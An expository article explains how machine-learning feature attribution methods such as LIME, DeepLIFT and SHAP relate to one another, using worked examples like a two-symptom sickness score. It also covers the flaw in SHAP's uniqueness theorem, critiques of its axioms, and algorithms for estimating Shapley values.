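# Unified frameworks for feature attribution and other interpretability methods

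## What feature attribution is and why researchers tried to unify it

Feature attribution explains a machine learning model's prediction for a particular input by giving each part of the input a number for how much it contributed. If a hospital's model puts a patient's risk of dying at 30 per cent, a feature attribution might assign most of that to her age and some to her blood pressure, and subtract a little for her normal temperature. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute these numbers, and the results often differ for the same prediction. A series of papers has therefore tried to show that the methods are versions of the same thing.

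A prediction model here is a function that takes an input and returns a number. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, the number is the score or probability of one class. The features are the separate parts of the input, such as the entries in a patient's record, the words of a message, or the pixels of a photograph. An explanation can use coarser features than the model does. For example, a text classifier may represent each word as a long list of numbers, while the explanation uses only which words are present. For images, explanations usually use super-pixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels that look alike.

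Some models, such as a linear model with three inputs, are simple enough to understand by reading their weights. Large neural networks are too complex for that, so researchers turned to post hoc explanations, which they compute after training and without changing the model. Many of these involve an explanation model, a simple model (usually linear) used in place of the complex one to help users understand a prediction.

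Explaining one prediction is different from describing the whole model. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with a classifier that separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. A global ranking of features would show only that petal size matters most across the data set. The individual explanations show that one flower is not a versicolor because its petals are too small, and another because its petals are too large. These effects point in opposite directions, so averaging over the data can cancel them out.

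Individual explanations can also expose a bad model that has high accuracy. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out examples. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, but it predicted the class well in that data set because it appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class.

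### The methods in circulation by 2017

Occlusion, the most direct method, covers part of the input and measures how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, hiding the dog's face made that probability drop sharply, and if the ball stayed in view, the network's top label became "tennis ball".

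Without removing any features, gradient methods compute the derivative of the output with respect to each one, which is how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. Baehrens and colleagues used these derivatives to explain classifiers in general. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked the pixels of an image by the size of the derivative, which takes a single backward pass through the network. These methods are weak where the output has levelled off, because the gradient there is close to zero even for the features that brought the output to that level.

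LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, works on any model that can return an output. It turns off random subsets of the input's words or super-pixels, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a linear model with only a few non-zero weights to the outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The linear model's weights are the attributions. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues require only local faithfulness, meaning that the explanation should accurately describe what the model does near this input but may be quite wrong elsewhere.

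Layer-wise relevance propagation, introduced in 2015, needs access to a neural network's internals. It works backwards from the output score, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, until the whole score has been distributed across the inputs.

DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), also works backwards, but on differences from a baseline, a reference input that the user picks to stand for the absence of the features. It divides the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for the baseline among the input features, so that their contributions sum to exactly that difference. According to *ISeeU* (2019), an application to predicting deaths in intensive care, the baseline may come from knowledge of the field or be the average input. *Towards Better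 Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) points out that working with differences eases the levelling-off problem of plain gradients.

Integrated gradients deals with the same problem by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the actual input. It then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline. These attributions also sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls this property completeness, though other authors call it local accuracy or efficiency.

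The remaining method, Shapley sampling, makes little sense without some game theory, and the game theory is easier with an example in hand.

### A sickness score with two symptoms

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, uses a toy model that takes two inputs and returns a sickness score.

| Symptoms present | Sickness score |
|---|---|
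| Neither | 0 |
| Fever only | 5 |
| Cough only | 5 |
| Fever and cough | 2 |

A patient has both symptoms and scores 2. How much of the 2 comes from the fever, and how much from the cough?

A coalition is a subset of features treated as present while the rest are treated as absent. Two features allow four coalitions, which are the rows of the table. The value function gives the model's output for each coalition, and here the table is the value function. The baseline is the patient with no symptoms, who scores 0. A marginal contribution is the change in the value function when one feature is added to a coalition. Fever's marginal contribution is +5 when it is added to the empty coalition, because the score goes from 0 to 5, and −3 when it is added to cough, because the score goes from 5 to 2. Cough has the same two marginal contributions.

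If we delete one symptom at a time from the actual patient, as occlusion does, the score rises from 2 to 5 either way. Each symptom therefore gets −3, as if it made the patient less sick. If we instead start with a healthy person and add one symptom at a time, each symptom gets +5. Both procedures are reasonable ways to describe the table, but they disagree even on the sign. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to 2, but they sum to −6 for the deletions and 10 for the additions.

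The difficulty comes from the interaction, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't account for. Fever alone adds 5 to the score and cough alone adds 5, so a patient with both would score 10 if the effects simply added up. The actual score is 2, which makes the interaction −8. The table doesn't determine how to treat that −8. One could divide it between the symptoms by some rule, report it as a third number next to the two 5s, or decide that there is no good answer here to how much is due to each symptom.

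Another difficulty is that most trained models cannot take an input with a missing feature, whereas the toy model's table lists the score when cough is absent. A model that expects a blood pressure needs some value for it, so whoever computes the attribution has to supply one. The simplest option is a single fixed value. Another is to average the model's output over many values, in one of two ways. An interventional value function draws the absent features from their own distribution, regardless of the present features, while a conditional value function averages over what is likely given the present features. If height is present and weight is absent, the interventional version will sometimes pair a very tall man's height with a child's weight, while the conditional version uses only weights that tall men have. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent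 of one another. Otherwise they give different tables for the same model and the same patient, even before any credit is divided among the features.

### The Shapley value

Game theorists had already studied the division problem with people in place of symptoms. In a cooperative game, players can join forces, and a function v(S) gives the amount that each coalition S can win. The problem is how to split the winnings if everyone cooperates. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed an answer in 1953, which *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes as a central concept of cooperative game theory.

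A player's Shapley value is their average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players could join a coalition one at a time, with every order equally likely. The marginal contribution in each order is what the coalition gains when that player joins.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, applied this rule to a market for gloves, where a pair sells for one dollar and an odd glove is worthless. In one case, one player owns a left glove and two others own a right glove each. The left-glove owner completes a pair unless he arrives first, so he earns the dollar in four of the six possible orders of arrival, and his value is about 67 cents. A right-glove owner earns it only by arriving after him and before the other right-glove owner, which happens in one order out of six and gives a value of about 17 cents. The three values sum to one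 dollar. The left-glove owner gets most of it because his glove is scarce, even though scarcity isn't written into the rule, and the other two still get something because either could complete a pair.

Shapley also showed that no other division meets all three of the following postulates. Interchangeable players receive the same amount (symmetry). The players together receive all of the winnings (efficiency, the older name for completeness). When two games are added together, each player receives the sum of their amounts from the separate games (additivity).

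When this method is applied to a model, the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. The calculation requires a value for every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each new feature, from four for two symptoms to more than a billion for 30 features. Shapley regression values, an early version, also required retraining the model on every subset of features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's Shapley sampling makes the calculation feasible. It leaves the model unchanged, fills in absent features with values from the training data, and estimates the average from a sample of coalitions. Lundberg and Lee note that Quantitative Input Influence, a project on algorithmic transparency, independently produced nearly the same procedure.

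### What a unification could offer

By 2017, a user could choose among methods that delete features, compute gradients, fit a linear model, pass scores backwards or average over coalitions of features. Lundberg and Lee wrote that it was often unclear how these methods were related and when to prefer one over another.

A common definition helps with the first complaint because it can reduce the difference between two methods to one visible choice. Simonyan and colleagues did this on a small scale in 2013, when they compared their gradients with the deconvolutional network, which Zeiler and Fergus used to project a network's internal activity back onto the image. They found that the two methods perform the same calculation except at the rectifier, a type of layer that sets negative values to zero. There, the gradient blocks the returning signal wherever the rectifier's original input was negative,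 while the deconvolutional network blocks it wherever the returning signal is negative. Similarly, Lundberg and Lee report that layer-wise relevance propagation is DeepLIFT with every reference activation set to zero. Users can then debate whether zero is a sensible reference, which is much more useful than debating which heat map looks more convincing.

Sarpong and Commey extend this kind of comparison to the whole field. They sort methods by the choices built into them: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare the input with, which path to follow from the reference to the input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to pass back through a network. They argue that every method makes such assumptions, so an attribution means little until its author states them.

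A more ambitious goal of unification is to give researchers a reason to prefer one method. If everyone accepts a few requirements and only one method meets them, the choice is no longer a matter of taste. Lundberg and Lee use a theorem to make this kind of claim for Shapley values, though how convincing it is depends on the requirements as much as on the proof. Unification can also yield new methods by recombining old ones. Their Kernel SHAP uses a regression like LIME's, with different weights chosen so that it produces Shapley values, and their Deep SHAP adapts DeepLIFT's backward pass for the same purpose.

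Showing that two methods share a formula does not establish that they serve the same purpose. Suppose a linear model's risk score rises by 0.2 points for every year of age, and a patient is 60 in a population whose average age is also 60. The gradient for age is 0.2. The Shapley value for age, measured against the average patient, is 0.2 times the difference between the patient's age and the average, which is zero. Both numbers are correct, and both can serve as weights in a linear explanation model. The gradient shows how the score would respond to a change in age, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know why this patient's score differs from the average, which requires the Shapley value. Neither number shows what a treatment would do for the patient, because that depends on causes in the world as well as on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish two further purposes,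 deciding whether to act on one prediction and deciding whether to deploy the model.

The proposals for unification start from different ideas. SHAP defines a feature's contribution as its Shapley value in a game where the winnings are the model's expected prediction. Under the local approximation view, an attribution method fits a simple function to the model around one input, and methods differ in how they define that neighborhood and measure the error. Functional decomposition splits the model into main effects and interactions, so each attribution method becomes a rule for handling terms like the −8 in the sickness score. A broader proposal applies one set of techniques to features, training examples (data attribution) and internal parts of the network such as neurons and attention heads (component attribution). Causal abstraction concerns only the internals, and researchers look for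 a simpler causal model whose variables respond to interventions in the same way as the corresponding parts of the network.

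## The SHAP argument for a single additive explanation

Lundberg and Lee argue for SHAP by defining a class of explanations broad enough to contain six existing methods, then listing three properties that, according to their Theorem 1, only one member of the class satisfies. They treat the other methods as approximations to that member. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) presented an early form of the idea and promised "axiom-based justifications for otherwise arbitrary parameter choices". An axiom here is a requirement that one accepts or rejects on its merits, before looking at any method's results.

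### Six methods in one form

Lundberg and Lee call a method an additive feature attribution method if its explanation model has the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ z′ᵢ

where the sum runs over the M features of the explanation. Each z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, so a string of ones and zeros stands for a coalition. The number φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and φ₀ is the explanation's output when every feature is absent. A separate mapping turns each string into an input that the model can process. For the sickness score the strings are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the explanation consists of φ₀, a number for fever and a number for cough.

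The six methods differ in what a 0 stands for and in how they arrive at the φᵢ.

| Method | What a 0 stands for | Where the φᵢ come from |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | A word left out, or a super-pixel replaced by the average of its neighbours | The weights of a fitted linear model |
| DeepLIFT | A feature set to the user's reference value | Contributions passed backwards through the network |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | A feature set to zero | The same backward pass, with all reference activations at zero |
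| Shapley regression values | A feature withheld from training | Differences between models retrained with and without the feature |
| Shapley sampling values | A feature replaced by values from the training data | A sampled average of marginal contributions |
| Quantitative Input Influence | As in Shapley sampling | A nearly identical sampled average |

LIME already fits the form because it produces a linear function of zeros and ones. DeepLIFT fits after a little rearranging. Its contributions sum to f(x) − f(r), where x is the actual input and r is the reference input. If φ₀ is f(r) and each φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, then g gives f(x) when every feature is present. Layer-wise relevance propagation also fits because it is a special case of DeepLIFT. For Shapley regression values, which were designed for linear models with correlated inputs, φ₀ is the output of a model trained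 on no features. Shapley sampling and Quantitative Input Influence have the same form.

Anyone can write any list of numbers, one per feature, in the additive form, so membership in this class is a weak requirement. LIME uses g as a stand-in for the model, fitting it to the model's outputs on many coalitions. DeepLIFT doesn't use those intermediate coalitions, and its g only records numbers obtained by other means. The common form therefore gives no reason to prefer one method, so any such reason has to come from the three properties.

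The form has no place for a separate interaction term, though, so an explanation must either include the −8 that arises when fever and cough occur together in the numbers for those two features or ignore it. Lundberg and Lee exclude interaction terms when they define the class, before they state any of the properties.

### Local accuracy, missingness and consistency

Local accuracy requires the explanation to match the model on the input that it explains:

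f(x) = g(x′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ x′ᵢ

Here x′ is the string that represents the actual input, usually all ones. When φ₀ equals the baseline prediction, local accuracy is the same as completeness. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) describes it as a kind of normalisation that makes the numbers easier to interpret. Local accuracy places no condition on g for any other coalition. An explanation that gives each symptom 1 point is locally accurate, even though its g returns 1 for a patient with only a fever and the model returns 5.

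Missingness requires a feature that the actual input lacks to receive nothing:

x′ᵢ = 0 implies φᵢ = 0

The missingness property covers cases where the input lacks a feature, such as after a failed measurement. All six methods satisfy it, and it holds automatically when the input has all its features.

Consistency compares two models on the same input. Let v and v′ be the value functions for models f and f′, and let S∖{i} be the coalition S without feature i. The requirement is:

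if v′(S) − v′(S∖{i}) ≥ v(S) − v(S∖{i}) for every coalition S, then φᵢ(f′, x) ≥ φᵢ(f, x)

Consistency means that if a feature's marginal contribution is at least as large in the new model as in the old one, whatever other features are present, its attribution must not fall. Suppose someone revises the sickness model so that a patient with both symptoms scores 4 instead of 2. Fever still adds 5 when it is the only symptom, but adding it to cough now lowers the score by 1 point rather than 3. Under a consistent method, fever's attribution can stay the same or rise. A method without this property could lower it, leading someone comparing the two versions to conclude wrongly that fever matters less in the revised model.

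Consistency also implies that a feature's attribution can depend only on that feature's own marginal contributions, a fact the uniqueness proof relies on. If a feature has identical marginal contributions in two models, the inequality holds in both directions, so its attribution must be identical too.

### The Shapley formula on the sickness score

Theorem 1 claims that, once the mapping from strings to inputs is settled, exactly one additive explanation has all three properties. Its attributions are the Shapley values:

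φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. The features in S can be ordered in |S|! ways, the features after i in (M − |S| − 1)! ways, and all M features in M! ways.

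With two symptoms, fever can join either the empty coalition or cough, and each case has a weight of 1/2. The calculation is:

φ(fever) = (5 − 0)/2 + (2 − 5)/2 = 2.5 − 1.5 = 1

Cough gets 1 by the same calculation, and the two values sum to the patient's score of 2. Each value is midway between the +5 from adding symptoms one at a time and the −3 from deleting them. Equivalently, each value is the symptom's own 5 plus half of the −8.

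The formula that Lundberg and Lee printed does not produce this result. It applies the weights to coalitions that already contain feature i, so for the patient with both symptoms it requires the factorial of −1, which is undefined. They acknowledged this typo in an errata document. Van Batenburg adds that M must count only the features present in the actual input. In his example with three features, one of them missing, the attributions from the printed formula sum to 1, although the prediction exceeds the baseline by 2. Fixing only the typo still gives a sum of 1. Both errors are in how the formula expresses the average over orders, and the definition itself is sound.

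### Why uniqueness needs symmetry

Theorem 1 depends on a 1985 result by H. Peyton Young. Young replaced additivity, one of Shapley's three postulates, with strong monotonicity. This is the same condition as consistency, but stated for players instead of features. He proved that the Shapley value is the only way to divide winnings that is symmetric, efficient and strongly monotonic. To apply this to a model, van Batenburg treats the features present in the input as the players, and defines a coalition's winnings as the model's output for that coalition minus its output for the empty one.

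The sickness score is small enough to show how the proof works. It adds 5 points if fever is present, adds 5 if cough is present, and subtracts 8 if both are. We start with a model that has only the −8 term, then add the other two terms back.

In the model with only the −8, fever and cough are interchangeable, and the attributions must sum to −8. By symmetry, each gets −4.

Restoring the 5 points for fever gives a patient with both symptoms a score of −3. Cough's marginal contributions are still 0 on its own and −8 after fever, so consistency keeps its attribution at −4. The attributions must sum to −3, which leaves 1 for fever.

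Finally, putting back the 5 points for cough restores the original table. Fever's marginal contributions don't change, so fever stays at 1, and since the total is now 2, cough also gets 1.

Young's general proof uses the same kind of reasoning, building games from simple components and starting with the games that have the fewest. In the example, we use symmetry in the model with only the −8, to divide that amount equally between the two symptoms. If we drop symmetry and assign all of the −8 to cough, the remaining steps still work and give 5 for fever and −3 for cough.

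Lundberg and Lee's three properties do not include symmetry. They say that consistency already implies it in their setting and refer to their supplementary material for a proof. We can test this claim with the attributions (5, −3), which come from a rule that always credits fever first and cough second. Fever gets its marginal contribution to the empty coalition, and cough gets its marginal contribution to fever. The rule satisfies local accuracy, since 5 − 3 = 2, and it satisfies missingness trivially, because the patient has both symptoms. It also satisfies consistency, because each attribution is a single marginal contribution, which can't fall if none of the feature's marginal contributions falls. Yet the rule violates symmetry, because fever and cough play identical roles in the table and get different numbers.

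So the three printed properties do not uniquely determine the Shapley values. Van Batenburg proves this for any number of features in a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, using a rule that removes features in a fixed order. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, an online comment on the theorem, shows more generally that any weighted average over orders satisfies the printed properties. For instance, if we give the fever-first order a weight of three quarters, fever gets 3 and cough gets −1.

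Both trace the mistake to the supplement, around equation 9, where the proof exchanges features i and j and treats the result as following from consistency. Van Batenburg points out that this exchange requires symmetry. According to the comment, it requires anonymity, the assumption that the names of the features cannot affect the attributions, which is stronger than symmetry. Consistency isn't enough because it only compares fever in one model with fever in another, never fever with cough. One peer reviewer for NIPS 2017, the conference that published the paper, listed a "novel and sound theoretical framework" among the paper's strengths.

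The repair is to add symmetry as a fourth property. Symmetry requires two features to get the same attribution if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition of the others. Van Batenburg proves that the Shapley values are the only explanation with all four properties. He has to limit symmetry to features that the actual input has, because otherwise it can conflict with missingness. Suppose two features are interchangeable, either one raises the output by 1, and the input has only one of them. Missingness gives the absent feature 0, symmetry would then give the present one 0 as well, and no attribution would account for the increase of 1. He limits consistency in the same way.

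This correction doesn't change any computed SHAP values, but it weakens Lundberg and Lee's conclusion that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. With symmetry added as a fourth property, such a method might violate only symmetry. For example, Lundberg and Lee argue that because DeepLIFT satisfies local accuracy and missingness, it must fail consistency wherever it differs from the Shapley values. The corrected theorem supports only the weaker claim that DeepLIFT fails consistency or symmetry.

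### What the theorem takes as given

Even the corrected theorem applies only after someone has defined the model's output when features are absent. In the sickness table, an absent symptom means the patient doesn't have it.

Suppose instead that an absent symptom means that we don't know whether the patient has it. In a population where half the people have a fever and, independently, half have a cough, the average score is (0 + 5 + 5 + 2)/4 = 3. If we know only that a patient has a fever, the average is (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5, and the same holds for cough. A patient with both still scores 2. Fever's Shapley value is now (3.5 − 3)/2 + (2 − 3.5)/2 = −0.5, and so is cough's. The model and the patient are the same as before, but each symptom has gone from raising the score by 1 to lowering it by 0.5. The first calculation compares the patient with a healthy person, and the second compares the patient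 with an average member of this population. Both sets of attributions satisfy all four properties, so the theorem doesn't determine which comparison to use.

Lundberg and Lee choose a conditional value function to define SHAP values, then assume feature independence and sometimes linearity to make the calculation practical. Each simplification can change the value function and therefore the attributions. Sarpong and Commey say that the value function is often the most consequential modelling decision in Shapley-based methods. Theorem 1 therefore establishes that the Shapley explanation is unique for a given value function. The same prediction can still have different explanations under different value functions, which a reader told only that SHAP values are "unique" could easily miss.

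### Do axioms for dividing money suit explanations?

The properties come from a theory about dividing winnings among people. Critics, including Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in 2021, object that such axioms suit dividing money better than explaining models. The objection is stronger for some axioms than for others. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* lists the 2021 work among several that found limitations in SHAP, and it offers a modified definition of the scores to remove some of these limitations.

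Completeness makes obvious sense for dividing money, because a team that has earned two dollars can pay out exactly two dollars. But a prediction doesn't have to be divided. One could instead explain the sickness score with the three numbers 5, 5 and −8, which reproduce the whole table. The explanation (1, 1) also adds up to the right score, but a person who sees that fever contributes 1 point would expect the score to fall without the fever, when it would rise from 2 to 5.

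Consistency makes sense for wages because a worker whose pay fell as her contribution grew would have a reason to contribute less. Features don't respond to incentives, but consistency still matters for them because people compare versions of a model and need a feature's attribution to move in the same direction as the model's reliance on it.

The argument over symmetry is about whether order matters. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* points out that a firm can subtract the cost of recruiting each member from the team's earnings, after which the order of recruitment is arbitrary. But one can't subtract the cost of a medical test, which is in dollars, from a probability of infection. And in practice people measure features in an order that reflects cost. A doctor examines a sore arm before ordering an X-ray. The examination may tell her a great deal at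 that stage but would add almost nothing after the X-ray, yet SHAP gives the two orders equal weight.

The comment also gives an invented example in which an analyst starts from a 10 per cent probability that a health-care worker has COVID-19. After learning that the worker has no dry cough, a fever and a positive nasal swab, she raises it to 98 per cent. The fever adds 10 percentage points if she learns of it first, but only 3 if she learns of it straight after the swab result. Averaged over all six orders in which she could learn the three facts, it adds about 7 points. If the clinic always takes the swab last, only two orders remain, and fever adds 10 points in both. That is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether temperature checks are worthwhile. Asymmetric Shapley values, a variant that drops the symmetry requirement, let the user weight the orders in this way.

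Defenders of axioms can answer some of this. Sarpong and Commey, who argue for the axiomatic approach in general and not for Shapley values in particular, note that whether a method satisfies an axiom is a mathematical fact, so it holds across data sets and benchmarks. They add that when two methods disagree, which one is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers, so stating the axioms turns an endless dispute into a modelling decision. The individual axioms can also be defended. Completeness gives attributions a unit, since they add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline. Symmetry is a sensible default for someone who knows nothing about the order in which features arrive, and even the comment accepts equal weights for exploratory work such as debugging a model.

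These replies seem adequate for symmetry, at least where the user has no outside knowledge to apply. They are less convincing for completeness when interactions are large, because attributions can add up correctly and still mislead. They also change the theorem's role. If choosing axioms is a modelling decision, Shapley values are right for people who want these four properties, but someone with a different purpose can reasonably want others. Lundberg and Lee claimed more when they wrote that Theorem 1 gives all additive methods a strong incentive to use SHAP values.

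### The 2017 experiments

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether the properties match what people expect from an explanation. They assumed that a good explanation of a model should agree with those given by people who understand the model. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide credit for an outcome among its inputs.

In one task, 30 people divided a sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. In another, 52 people divided money among three men in a short story, who together earn a dollar for each quiz question that the highest scorer answers correctly. The first man gets five right, the second four and the third none, so they earn five dollars. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. Either of the first two men could have earned four dollars alone, so they split that amount equally, and the first man gets the fifth dollar because his extra correct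 answer earned it. Lundberg and Lee compared the most common human answer in each task with each method's output, and reported much stronger agreement with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

We can't learn much about the theorem from the sickness task. Fever and cough are interchangeable in it, so anyone who treats them equally and wants the numbers to sum to 2 will answer 1 and 1. Every symmetric and complete method gives the same answer, whether or not it satisfies consistency. The quiz task is more informative, because a person could reasonably give all five dollars to the winner or divide them in proportion to correct answers, and either choice would depart from the Shapley values. But the quiz task is about dividing money, so we would expect agreement there even if the critics are right that the axioms belong to that setting. In both tasks, the instruction to assign credit also steers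 people towards numbers that add up, so the results are little evidence of whether people would choose a complete explanation if they could mention an interaction. Lundberg and Lee also report only the most common answer, so a reader can't tell how many participants disagreed with it.

They also compared LIME, SHAP, the original DeepLIFT and a version of DeepLIFT that its developers had revised to approximate Shapley values more closely. The test used a network trained to classify handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection; both the network and the main example came from the DeepLIFT paper. Each method scored the pixels in an image of an 8 by how much they contributed to a classification of 8 rather than 3. Lundberg and Lee then masked the 20 per cent of pixels that, according to those scores, would do most to turn the 8 into a 3, and measured the change in the log odds between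 the two digits. They concluded that, over 20 randomly chosen images, better estimates of SHAP values gave better results.

This test checks the attributions against the network's behaviour and avoids the problem of asking people to divide money. Lundberg and Lee also made some allowance for LIME by modifying it to work on single pixels and giving it the same 50,000 samples as SHAP. However, both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised version of the network's linear layer, while SHAP and LIME explained its final output, so some of the difference between them may come from the choice of target. The test used twenty images, one network and one pair of digits, which is enough to show that Shapley-like scores can find pixels that matter to a classifier. It doesn't show that consistency or symmetry is the reason, because it never compares two models or two interchangeable features.

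## How SHAP values are computed

Computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating the value function for all 2^M coalitions of M features. That is 16,384 evaluations for a text of 14 words, and about 6 × 10²³ for a patient record with 79 entries. Each evaluation can also take many runs of the model. For example, an interventional value function that fills in absent features from 50 background examples needs 50 runs per coalition.

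No known method computes exact SHAP values quickly for every model. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes exact computation as NP-hard in general. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) cites work by Van den Broeck and colleagues and by Huang and Marques-Silva for the result that exact computation is #P-hard for certain games and machine learning models. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

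Computing SHAP values exactly can be as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. Suppose a model returns 1 if its M yes-or-no inputs satisfy a formula and 0 otherwise, and absent features are filled in by fair coin flips. By completeness, the attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. Anyone who could compute them quickly could therefore work out the average prediction and multiply it by 2^M to get the number of solutions. The features in this example are independent, so independence alone doesn't make the problem easy. A fast method has to exploit the structure of a particular kind of model or approximate the values.

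### From conditional expectation to linearity

Lundberg and Lee start from the conditional value function and simplify it twice:

E[f(z) | z_S] ≈ E_absent[f(z)] ≈ f(z_S, E[z_absent])

The first expression is the conditional value function, where z_S stands for the present features. The second assumes that the features are independent, which turns it into the interventional value function. The third also assumes that the model is linear, so running it once with the absent features set to their averages gives the same answer. A model with thresholds may give a different answer. For example, if a model outputs 1 for blood pressure above 140 and 0 otherwise, and half the patients are at 100 and half at 160, its average output is one half, but its output at the average blood pressure of 130 is zero.

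| Tool | Where it stops | What makes it fast |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent Tree SHAP | Conditional expectation, estimated from counts stored in the tree | Each leaf depends on few features |
| Interventional Tree SHAP | Independence | Each leaf depends on few features |
| Shapley sampling, Kernel SHAP | Independence, or linearity if the average input is the only background example | Sampling some of the coalitions |
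| Linear SHAP | Independence | A formula, because the model is linear |
| Deep SHAP | Linearity | Combining exact values for small parts of a network |

Linear SHAP is the simplest method. For a model f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b with independent features, the attribution of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), as in the earlier example of the patient's age. It requires no sampling, and the second approximation introduces no error because the model is linear. Lundberg and Lee give φ₀ as b, but φ₀ and the attributions add up to the prediction only if φ₀ is the average prediction, which equals b only when Σ wᵢE[xᵢ] = 0.

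### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP works on any model. It runs a regression on sampled coalitions, as LIME does, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived instead of choosing by hand. Their Theorem 2 states that the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values if the fit minimises squared error, has no penalty for complexity, and weights each coalition z′ by the Shapley kernel:

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z′|) |z′| (M − |z′|)]

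Here |z′| is the number of features present and C(M, |z′|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, which gives them infinite weight. The fit must therefore match the model exactly on those two, so φ₀ equals the baseline prediction and the attributions satisfy completeness.

For fever and cough, φ₀ is 0 and the two attributions must sum to 2. The coalitions that remain are fever alone and cough alone, both with a score of 5 and a weight of 1/2. Least squares therefore minimises

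½(5 − φ_fever)² + ½(5 − φ_cough)²

subject to φ_fever + φ_cough = 2. The minimum is at 1 and 1, the Shapley values from before. The fit to the two single-symptom scores is poor, but it is the best that a linear function can do under the constraint.

Comparing two features, i and j, shows why the regression reproduces an average over orderings. Coalitions that contain both features or neither drop out of the least-squares equation for the difference φᵢ − φⱼ. This leaves the gap between v(T ∪ {i}) and v(T ∪ {j}) for each coalition T of the other features. There are C(M − 2, |T|) such coalitions of each size, and the kernel weight is 1/[M · C(M − 2, |T|)], so every size has the same total weight. The difference φᵢ − φⱼ is thus the average gap at each size, averaged over the sizes. The Shapley formula gives the same difference for every pair of features, and completeness fixes the sum of the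 values, so the values themselves must also agree.

We can check this with more than two players by using the three men in the quiz story. Alone, the winner earns 5 dollars and the third man earns nothing, a gap of 5. If the second man is already playing, the winner raises the total from 4 to 5 and the third man leaves it at 4, a gap of 1. The average gap is 3, which matches the difference between their Shapley values of 3 and 0.

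While writing their paper, Lundberg and Lee found that econometricians already had an equivalent formulation. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) credits the theorem to Charnes and colleagues (1988). The theorem is useful in practice because it lets each model evaluation inform all M attributions, whereas plain Shapley sampling uses an evaluation for at most two.

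Lundberg and Lee tested this advantage on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its input features and one that used only 3 of 100. They explained a single input for each tree, repeated every estimate 200 times at each sample size, and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles for one feature. Kernel SHAP needed fewer model evaluations than Shapley sampling for similar accuracy, and LIME's values could differ markedly from the SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee ran Kernel SHAP with a debiased lasso, a regression that favours solutions with many zeros. This suits the second tree, so that comparison probably makes Kernel SHAP look better than it would on a model that uses every feature.

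### Better estimates from the same number of runs

Paired sampling, a simple change, has been the largest improvement to Kernel SHAP. It samples each coalition of features together with its complement, the coalition of all the features left out. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved in *PolySHAP* that this gives exactly the same estimates as fitting a second-order polynomial, which has a term for every pair of features, without the extra computation.

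The 2026 work on the odd estimator explains why. Any value function splits into an even part, which has the same value for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign between them. In the sickness score, the even part is 1 for neither symptom, 5 for either one and 1 for both. Adding fever changes the even part by +4 in one order and −4 in the other. These changes cancel, so the even part contributes nothing to fever's Shapley value. The odd part is −1 for neither symptom, 0 for either one and 1 for both, so fever adds 1 to it in either order. All of the Shapley value comes from the odd part. Paired sampling separates the two parts, so errors in the even part no longer affect the estimate.

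Sampling coalitions in proportion to the Shapley kernel favours very small and very large ones. Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, improves on this by giving every coalition size the same chance. It guarantees a nearly optimal linear fit with a number of samples that grows only slightly faster than linearly in M. The remaining error scales with how badly the best linear function fits the model, so the guarantee is weak when features interact strongly.

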